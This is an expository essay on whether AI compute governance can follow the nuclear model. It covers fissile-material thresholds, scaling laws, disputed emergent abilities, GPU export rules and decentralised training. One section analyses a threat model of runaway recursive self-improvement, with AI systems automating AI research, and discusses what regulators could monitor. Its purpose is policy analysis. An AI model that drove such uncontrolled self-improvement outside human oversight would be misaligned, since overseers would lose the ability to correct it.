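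Physical facts also make the nuclear convention easier to keep than Schelling's emphasis on expectations might suggest. Radiation gives people a reason to fear even a small nuclear weapon, and people can tell from the debris that somebody has used one. Versions of the W54 warhead had yields from 10 to 1,000 tons of TNT, and thermonuclear weapons go up to tens of millions of tons, so an army that has accepted the smallest nuclear weapons faces no obvious technical limit on moving to larger ones. Conventional bombs soon become too heavy for an aircraft as they get larger.

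The argument from escalation is weaker. Brodie's RAND study *Escalation and Nuclear Option* suggested that using tactical nuclear weapons, or threatening to, might often stop a war from growing. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so nobody can settle the disagreement from experience. Schelling admitted that he didn't know what would have happened if Truman had used them in Korea. Horror at their use might have strengthened the taboo, or they might have come to seem useful.

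Another problem with using Schelling to defend limits on computers is that his convention restrains the *use* of weapons that several states already own, while compute governance mostly concerns who may own machines and what they may train. The control of nuclear materials is a closer parallel.

### What the law controls

American law lets private companies buy large amounts of ordinary explosives. A quarry needs a federal licence or permit, its staff go through background checks, and it has to keep records and store the explosives securely. It can then set off more than 10 tons in one blast. No private company can get a licence for a nuclear bomb with a yield of 10 tons, so the difference in treatment does not depend on size.

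International controls focus on the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of either (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert these materials to military use. Its record is good, with Iraq in the late 1980s and North Korea as the main failures. Afina and Lewis are among the critics who think AI has no equivalent material.

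Any nuclear bomb needs fissile material, but the thresholds in the rules are partly a matter of choice. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and the IAEA calls it highly enriched from 20% upward. The critical mass of a bare sphere falls as enrichment rises, with no jump at 20%. It is about 780 kg just below that level, 185 kg at 45% and 52 kg when the uranium-235 is nearly pure. Below a physical limit somewhere near 5%, no amount of uranium metal will sustain the fast reaction that a bomb needs. Officials chose a higher threshold because a bomb made from uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% would be impractically heavy.

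Many research reactors use fuel enriched to 19.75%, a figure chosen to stay just below the 20% line. Enriching uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, so a government with a large stock of this fuel is much closer to a bomb than you might expect from the label "low-enriched".

The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics call these figures too high, and the plutonium figure is larger than the 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. Inspectors use the figures to set their goals, but states still may not hide smaller amounts. Inspectors have to track small amounts too, because four thefts of 2 kg of plutonium add up to one significant quantity.

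Fissile material fails the test on combination, since harmless pieces can add up to a dangerous whole. The control system therefore tracks small quantities, which is what opponents of compute governance fear would happen with computers. These controls haven't spread to dynamite or into people's homes because so few people have any use for the materials. But a rule that had to track small numbers of gaming cards would affect millions of people.

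Criminal law sometimes makes no distinction between nuclear bombs and other bombs. The American statute on weapons of mass destruction covers ordinary explosive bombs and grenades as well as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Prosecutors used it against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers whose pressure-cooker bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013. Congress had good reason to treat both kinds of bomb alike in punishing attacks on crowds while setting different rules for who may own them.

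The critic of 2016 was therefore right that nuclear bombs are different in kind, but the difference lies in how they release energy and what they are made of. Those are facts of nature, and they have not changed since 1945, even though designers have learned to use less material and enrichment has become easier. The 20% mark, the significant quantities and the refusal to use even the smallest warhead are conventions based on those facts. Giant computers and laptops do the same kind of arithmetic, so supporters of the analogy have to find a natural difference in the chips, or in something that happens only when enough chips work together.

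## Whether capability jumps at some amount of compute

If capability jumps once enough chips work together, researchers should see the jump when they compare larger and larger models. AI companies have made many such comparisons because they want to know what a training run will produce before spending tens of millions of dollars on it. In these comparisons, a model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

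### The smooth curve

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its error on that token, which researchers call the loss, is −ln p. That is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The average loss over a large body of text follows a scaling law, which researchers often write like this:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. L₀ is the error that no model could remove, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published a law of this kind in 2022, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the basic model.

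Suppose α is 0.3. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten then roughly halves the second term, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, whether the model grows from 100 million parameters to a billion or from 100 billion to a trillion. The formula has no threshold like the point at which a pile of uranium becomes critical. A regulator who looked only at loss would have no reason to prefer a line at 10^26 FLOP to one at 10^25.

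Broader measures follow much the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this score has risen almost linearly with the natural logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 6.5. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points, whatever the starting amount. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

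An average can hide jumps, though. If a thousand abilities each appeared suddenly, but each at a different amount of compute, the average would still rise smoothly. A regulator worried about one ability, such as helping somebody make a virus, would have to look at it separately.

### Abilities that seem to appear at once

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an individual ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their description of this pattern, in which performance stays near random up to "a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rises well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translating after a few examples among the abilities that seemed to behave this way.

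The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a similar point in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022). He argued that larger AI systems would keep behaving in new and surprising ways, as uranium does above its critical mass. The post is part of his series *More Is Different for AI*, named after a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

One of Steinhardt's examples from AI was GPT-3's translation. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, its score rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million parameters to 400 million. Another example was "grokking", in which a network trained on small mathematical puzzles learned its training examples perfectly within 1,000 steps but failed on almost all new ones. Its performance on new puzzles suddenly began to improve after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

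Steinhardt used "emergence" for any change in quality that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only for a sharp one. Uranium is an example of a phase transition. The division of labour is an example of emergence without a sharp change. Nearly everyone in a small early population had to farm, while larger and denser populations could spare people for other work, but no particular number of inhabitants marked the change. Giant computers might differ from ordinary ones as a city differs from a village. The difference would then be real but would not give lawmakers an amount of compute at which to set a threshold. Steinhardt also conceded that his list of examples probably suffered from selection bias, and that the size at which translation improved depended on the text used for training.

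A system can change in kind without a sudden rise in its test scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that in complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a few new variables can replace a detailed account of its many parts, as temperature does for the molecules of a gas. By that definition, whether scores on a multiple-choice test jump or rise smoothly is poor evidence of whether a system has emergent properties.

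### What the scoring rule does

Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued in 2023 that many of the reported jumps came from how the tests were scored. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer noticed that the jumps appeared under a few specific metrics that were harsher on small models. His group looked at 29 metrics and concluded, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that all-or-nothing or otherwise nonlinear metrics produce apparent jumps, while linear and continuous ones show smooth, predictable progress.

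Suppose that the answer to a question is ten tokens long and the examiner gives a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it scores p^10:

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The middle column improves steadily, but the last one goes from almost nothing to almost certain success. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the jump looks even sharper if researchers have tested only a few sizes of model. Without the middle row, the score would leap from 0.1% to 90%. The scaling law can also produce this effect by itself. The chance of getting all ten tokens right is e^(−10L), where L is the average loss on those tokens, so a smooth fall in loss appears as a sudden rise in success.

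This is useful to a regulator because it suggests that the jumps may be predictable, although Wei and colleagues had described emergent abilities as unpredictable. If someone can measure the accuracy per token in small models and extrapolate it, they can estimate at what scale the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply, before anyone trains a model that large.

### When every step has to succeed

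For some harms, an all-or-nothing metric is the right one. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a company's network has not taken it over. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* makes the related point that the choice of metric depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. Schaeffer's argument therefore explains how steady progress at each step could produce the increase in danger, but doesn't make that increase an illusion.

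It is less clear that the increase would be sharp enough to provide a natural place to draw a regulatory line. The figures in the next table are invented, based on the assumptions that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails at each step 20% of the time and that each tenfold increase in compute halves this rate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Failure rate per step | Success over 32 steps | Success over 320 steps |
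|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 20% | 0.08% | almost zero |
| 10^25 | 10% | 3.4% | almost zero |
| 10^26 | 5% | 19% | almost zero |
| 10^27 | 2.5% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 10^28 | 1.25% | 67% | 1.8% |

The largest of these models is more than 800 times as likely as the smallest to complete the 32-step attack, but no row is an obvious place for the line. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance of success, the failure rate per step has to fall 21-fold, from about 7% to about 0.33%. Under these assumptions, that takes more than 10,000 times as much compute. Even if doubling compute halved the failure rate, it would take 21 times as much, which is a far more gradual change than uranium undergoes near its critical mass. A longer attack moves the rise to higher levels of compute but doesn't make it any steeper.

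Where the rise occurs also depends on how many times the attacker can try. The 10^25 model in the table succeeds only 3.4% of the time, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders, and some crimes leave little room for trial and error. A threshold for dangerous models would have to account for these factors, which are not properties of the model.

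Real attacks also differ from the table because some steps are much harder than others. If a model could do 31 steps easily but could not do the remaining one at all, its overall score would stay at zero until it learned that one skill. Learning it suddenly would make the model suddenly more dangerous, so it matters whether single skills ever appear that way.

### Jumps that remain under other measures

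Du and colleagues tested the Stanford explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They gave MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, to copies of models saved at different points during training. They scored the answers as right or wrong, as is usual, and also with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each choice and the true value, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four choices a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and one that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 scores 0.

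All three measures improved markedly once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Du and colleagues concluded that the tipping point remains even with continuous metrics, and proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. Their result supports some kind of natural threshold, but in loss rather than compute. Under the scaling law, a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, using a different amount of compute. Cleaner training text can also lower the loss. A compute threshold based on one group of models might therefore be wrong for another.

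*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear. It points to jumps that remain in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clocks), questions about the periodic table, and French-to-English translation. Schaeffer's group had found few emergent results, but the survey questions their criterion, which required a score to vary by about 100 times the median difference between models.

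Other experiments suggest that luck explains part of the disagreement. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same design, data and compute can end differently. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models to add, then tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, some models did well and others badly, with few in between. The researchers could plot either a sudden jump or a smooth rise for the same task, depending on which runs they chose.

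In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. They examined ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeating sequence. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a different time in each run. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

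The researchers traced the change to the model's attention patterns, which control which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. When they took a few patterns from just after the jump and put them into the version saved just before it, they recovered most of the ability. This is better evidence of a real jump than a test score, because it identifies a change inside the model and because probability is a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in small models. However, GPT-3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model Baherwani and colleagues studied, and continuing a repeated sequence is not dangerous. It is still a guess that dangerous skills in frontier models arise the same way.

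Even if they do, the results would not give regulators a single compute threshold. Of two models trained with the same amount of compute, one can have a skill that the other lacks, so compute determines only the probability that a model has the skill. The amount of compute at which the jump occurs also depends on the model's design. On one artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues found that an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, was ten times better at learning the required pattern. Unlike a given arrangement of uranium, which has one critical mass, a language model has thousands of skills, each of which may appear at a different amount of compute.

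### AI research that speeds itself up

These separate improvements might turn into a single large change if AI systems become good enough at AI research to help build better systems, which would be better still at research. Yudkowsky compared this process to a pile of uranium, as Grace explained, and it is the closest counterpart to critical mass that anyone has proposed for AI.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, worked out when such a reaction would sustain itself. Their condition depends on a feedback gain, which we can write as:

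g = r × s × m

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The factor s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The factor m is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times more efficient.

If g is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the loop speeds up progress by a limited amount. With steady growth in the other inputs and a constant gain, progress would be 1/(1 − g) times as fast as without the loop, so a gain of 0.5 would double the speed. The same formula applies to a chain of fissions in a pile just below critical mass. If g is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds another researcher or chip, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. In theory, this is more extreme than a nuclear chain reaction because the rate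 of growth itself rises, while the number of fissions grows at a constant rate.

They put r at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, and m at about 6.5. The gain therefore reaches 1 when s is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured s directly, so the estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit, and the company's best models had gained about 16 points since then. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. This implies a gain of slightly under 0.6, which would make progress a little more than twice as fast but would not cause runaway progress.

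Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the effect of each point to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

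Another paper from September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about the present but raises more concern about the next few years. They wrote that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

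They also considered what would happen if AI did all the research. In their model, doubling the quality of the software then doubles the effective number of automated researchers, so s × m equals 1 and only r matters. An earlier study by Ho and Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With the averages from that study, each doubling in software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

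That forecast assumes there are no other obstacles, and the estimates of r are weak. For two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so Ho and Whitfill may have credited software with progress that depended on hardware. The finding that the threshold is still some way off is also fragile. If r were 1.9 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the required 15% would fall to about 8%, just below their estimate for today's models. This is only a rough check, because the two papers count research effort differently.

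### How a shortage of compute could stop the loop

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a new training method is convincing only after a trial one hundredth the size of a frontier run. If the frontier run becomes ten times as large, so does the trial, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only a tenth as many trials. Adding millions of automated researchers would then mostly increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested. Better algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for the trial and the frontier run in the same proportion.

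According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. It is not known whether they do. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in very large models, but researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small runs, and automated researchers might get better at it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. A legal threshold that counts only a model's final run would therefore miss most of the compute involved in the feedback. A rule based on cluster size would capture more of it.

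Time is another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A nuclear bomb gets through its eighty doublings almost instantly, but frontier training runs can take three months or more. At three months each, eighty generations would take 20 years, though each could bring much more than a doubling. Chan and colleagues note that companies may be able to shorten the loop by improving an existing model without retraining it. But even a much faster loop would give inspectors time to visit a building.

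### Whether the point would be a fixed amount of compute

A company could raise its gain above 1 without buying any chips, for example by finding a training method that makes its models better at research or by automating a task that had been delaying the rest of the work. Two companies with identical clusters could therefore have different gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the outcome depends on the gain, the delay before an improvement feeds back into research, and how quickly further progress gets harder, none of which is an amount of compute.

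Critical mass also varies with the arrangement of the material. Physicists can calculate it for each arrangement, and the result does not change over time, but nobody can calculate a laboratory's gain from the number of its chips.

Compute still matters a great deal because it determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company with a thousandth of that capacity could run 20,000, which is still more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. The number of automated researchers falls in proportion to the hardware, with no threshold at which it suddenly drops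 to zero.

A better argument for treating giant computers as special comes from evidence that some algorithms pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, in arbitrary units. With 10 units of compute, capability reaches 100 once A is 10, and better algorithms do not raise it further. With 1,000 units, capability can keep rising to a million. If real algorithms behaved like this, the owners of small machines could copy every discovery made in a giant data centre and still have less capable systems. Actual progress seems to favour large scales less strongly. But to the extent that it does favour them, a runaway would need a giant computer, though owning one would not be enough to start it.

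To tell whether a runaway was close, a regulator would therefore need to look at how the machines were being used. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. They think the strictest rules should apply to companies whose systems are especially capable at AI research, a criterion based on ability rather than compute.

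Such reports might give some warning, as the rising neutron count did for Fermi's team in Chicago. Progress would eventually be twice as fast as without the feedback at a gain of 0.5, five times as fast at 0.8 and ten times as fast at 0.9, so the acceleration should be visible before the gain reached 1. But Fermi's team could stop and take a reading after every layer, whereas AI companies keep adding chips while they compete with one another. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much of the companies' research budgets goes to running automated researchers.

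## Whether ordinary machines can do a giant computer's work

If some dangerous kinds of progress need a giant computer, a regulator still has to know whether that computer must be a single machine in a data centre. Somebody might get the same result from many gaming cards, or from small machines all over the world connected by the internet.

### A gaming card and an AI chip

Nvidia makes both the most popular gaming cards and the most popular AI chips. The table compares its top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, with two of its AI chips, the H100 and the newer B200. The technical figures come from Nvidia's specifications, but the AI chip prices are estimates because Nvidia doesn't publish them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) assumes $25,000 for an H100, while Alexander gives $40,000.

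| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 80 | 180 |
| Speed of reading memory (GB/s) | 1,790 | 3,350 | about 8,000 |
| Link to other chips, both directions (GB/s) | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Price | $2,000 | $25,000–40,000 | $30,000–40,000 |

The RTX 5090 is about twice as fast as the "good gaming card" in the earlier calculations. It has a fifth of the H100's speed for less than a tenth of the price, because H100 buyers are also paying for memory and links between chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that AI chips were about three times as fast as consumer chips at training large models in 2025, and that this advantage will grow to about fivefold by 2035.

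A factor of three to five is small for a difference in kind, and Nvidia created some of it by choice. The RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, had a connector for a fast link to a second card, but Nvidia left the connector off the next two generations. The licence for its gaming software also forbids most uses in data centres. Between the two classes, Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with the same chip design as the RTX 5090. It has 96 GB of memory, more than an H100, and costs about $8,500. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its cheap products from competing with its expensive ones. A regulator can use the resulting gap, but Nvidia could close much of it at any time.

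### What the export rules measure

American officials have had to define an AI chip since October 2022, when they restricted sales to China. Their first rule covered chips with both a Total Processing Performance (the score MIRI's researchers later used in their treaty) of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s. Link speed was a sensible thing to measure, since a giant cluster needs fast links and a gaming computer doesn't. But Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them.

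In October 2023 the government dropped the test on links. A chip was now restricted if it scored 4,800 or more, whatever its links. Since a manufacturer could have got round this by selling several small chips in place of a large one, the new rule added a measure called performance density:

performance density = Total Processing Performance / chip area in square millimetres

A chip that scored as low as 1,600 was also restricted if its density was at least 5.92. Lighter controls applied at lower densities, and the H20, the cut-down model for China described earlier, fell just below their thresholds. It scored 2,368, and one of the limits was 2,400.

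Many gaming cards are dense enough to fail this test. The RTX 4080 scores about 3,100 on a chip of 379 square millimetres, a density of 8.2. It was exempt because the density test applied only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. The rule covered a gaming card only if it scored 4,800 or more, so the line between the two classes depended partly on what the manufacturer said the product was for.

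The RTX 4090, then the best gaming card on sale, scored about 5,300, so the rule covered it. Exporters of consumer cards could, however, use a lighter procedure that began with a notice to the government. Nvidia soon released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700. Chinese gamers lost little, but the case supports those who expect definitions of an AI chip to widen, because a threshold that officials had chosen for data centres reached a household product within a year.

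Nvidia's next generation of cards, however, gives some support to Alexander's idea of redesigned consumer chips. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700, because the rule counts a faster and less exact way of doing 16-bit arithmetic than the one in the table. For the Chinese version, Nvidia cut the advertised AI speed by 29% and left the number of graphics cores and the amount of memory unchanged. So a manufacturer can make a card at least modestly worse at AI without making it much worse at games.

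In January 2026 the American government relaxed its policy on China. It had normally refused licences for restricted chips, but it would now consider each application for a chip that scored below 21,000 and had a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, since it scores about the same as an H100 and has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, but the B200, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten, besides meeting the conditions on customers and testing described earlier, chipmakers must certify that their customers have promised not to disclose the weights (the parameters) of any AI trained on the chips without informing the government.

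These export rules do not limit what an American household may own. They show that officials can separate most gaming cards from most AI chips using a few measurements and each product's purpose.

### A hall full of gaming cards

A government or company that can't buy AI chips could put gaming cards in a data centre instead. After the 2023 rule, technology journalists reported that Chinese workshops were stripping RTX 4090s and rebuilding them to fit AI servers. IAPS estimated that a national stockpile of consumer cards would let China replicate GPT-4 quickly, but not keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

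At three gaming cards to one AI chip, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 300,000 RTX 5090s. The gaming cards alone could draw about 170 megawatts, against 70 for the H100s. They would cost about $600 million, much less than the H100s, yet the big AI companies buy H100s. Electricity, servers and Nvidia's licence must be part of the reason, but the three-to-one ratio probably also understates the gaming cards' disadvantage when hundreds of thousands of them have to work together.

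A well-written rule would still cover a hall like this, because the hall is a giant computer made of inferior parts. It is also easier to find than one made of H100s because it uses more power. A rule that covered only chips marketed for data centres would miss it, which is a good reason to regulate the whole installation and not just the chip.

### Why training needs fast links

Cards that stay in people's homes are much harder to use. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. Each group calculates how its copy's parameters should change. Before starting the next batch of text, the groups have to combine their results so that every copy changes in the same way. Within a group, the chips also pass intermediate results to each other, because no single chip can hold the whole model. Transformer's *Decentralized training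 isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

The time needed to send one full set of changes is:

time = parameters × bits per parameter / link speed

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 GB. The last column below assumes 235,000 rounds of updates, the number that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates for a run like DeepSeek-V3's.

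| Link | Speed | One set of changes | 235,000 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 5.2 hours | 139 years |
| Very fast home or office line | 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 8.3 years |
| Standard data-centre link | 400 Gbit/s | 2.8 seconds | 7.6 days |

This estimate counts only one transfer per round, while a real system has to both send and receive changes. Epoch AI did the full calculation for a model with 671 billion 32-bit parameters and found that it would take 5,000 years over home connections. A data centre can also send data while its chips keep calculating, which means that much of its 7.6 days adds nothing to the total time.

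### Exchanging data less often

Researchers have found ways around much of this. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their accumulated changes and start again from the result. The group could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in the model's performance. At that interval, the example above would need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the time spent sending data would fall from 8.3 years to about six days at 1 Gbit/s, and from 139 years to about 100 days on a typical home upload connection.

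Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the changes to fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. They can also send one part of the model while another part is still training. Epoch AI reports that a version of DiLoCo combining some of these methods needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging several different models works less well than training one. Epoch AI cites experiments in which eight sites needed about 1.5 times as much compute as a single site to reach the same result. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate extrapolates from eight sites to more than a thousand times as many.

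Memory is a bigger obstacle to using home computers. Under DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model, and the usual training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its latest change and a running record of earlier changes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 GB at every site, the memory of 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s. DiLoCo makes it practical to link many small data centres rather than many homes.

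To use machines with less memory, developers have to split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This brings back some of the constant traffic that DiLoCo removed, but the traffic grows more slowly than the work as models get bigger. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the calculation each machine does, so machines training bigger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research, a company that develops these methods, has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters through a network of volunteers. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* accepts that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre but claims that there is "no core technical blocker". The company has an interest in saying so, though Epoch AI also expects that bandwidth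 won't limit decentralised training soon.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of decentralised training. A big company can spread one run over several of its own data centres, or a community can pool its machines over the internet. Companies are interested in the first kind because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be a giant computer on its own, so such a run is a problem only for a rule that doesn't add up the computers one company owns.

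The community runs are the ones a rule about giant computers might miss, and so far they have been small. The company Prime Intellect organised one in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which took 6×10^22 FLOP. The run used at most 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, spread across three continents. The servers typically worked independently for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7 minutes. The model was about as capable as one trained in the usual way with a similar amount of compute, so the loss from spreading out the work was modest at that size.

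At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than the run behind xAI's Grok 4. According to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8×10^23 FLOP. 0G Labs claims in a press release to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections, but we can't judge the size of a run from the number of parameters alone.

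Alexander's figure of 0.1% of frontier scale matches Epoch AI's, though it may now be slightly too high for decentralised training. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs grow about fivefold a year, and if they grew that much in the year after Grok 4, Covenant-72B reached only about 0.02% of the frontier. Alexander is right that the largest decentralised runs used AI chips. Those runs show that people can train a model in several places at once, but they are very little evidence of what ordinary computers can do.

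A small fraction of the compute used in frontier training runs can still be a lot. Covenant-72B used more compute than GPT-3 and nearly half the maximum that MIRI's researchers would allow anybody to use. Under their agreement, its developers would have needed approval and monitoring. Whether decentralised training undermines a rule therefore depends heavily on where the rule sets its compute threshold.

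### How far decentralised runs could grow

The largest decentralised training runs have grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly twentyfold a year. If that continued while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because of the hardware they would need. The largest active network it found, which belongs to the company behind Covenant-72B, had a useful speed of about 9×10^17 FLOP/s, compared with about 3×10^20 for a frontier data centre of the time. At those speeds, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the data centre four days and the network three and a half years.

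To estimate how large such a network might become, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. The biggest volunteer project was Folding@home, whose members lent their machines to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s, which over 100 days comes to about 2×10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3×10^27 FLOP.

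Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison for decentralised training. Folding@home's volunteers ran separate pieces of work that needed almost no contact with each other, so its peak speed is well above what the same machines could have put into training one model. Bitcoin pays people for taking part, and much of its equipment sits in industrial buildings that an inspector could find. Its machines are also built for one calculation and can't train models. Bitcoin does show how much money a decentralised network can attract if it is profitable, but nobody has yet made decentralised training profitable on that scale.

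| Training run, limit or estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 |
| MIRI researchers' proposed ban | 10^24 |
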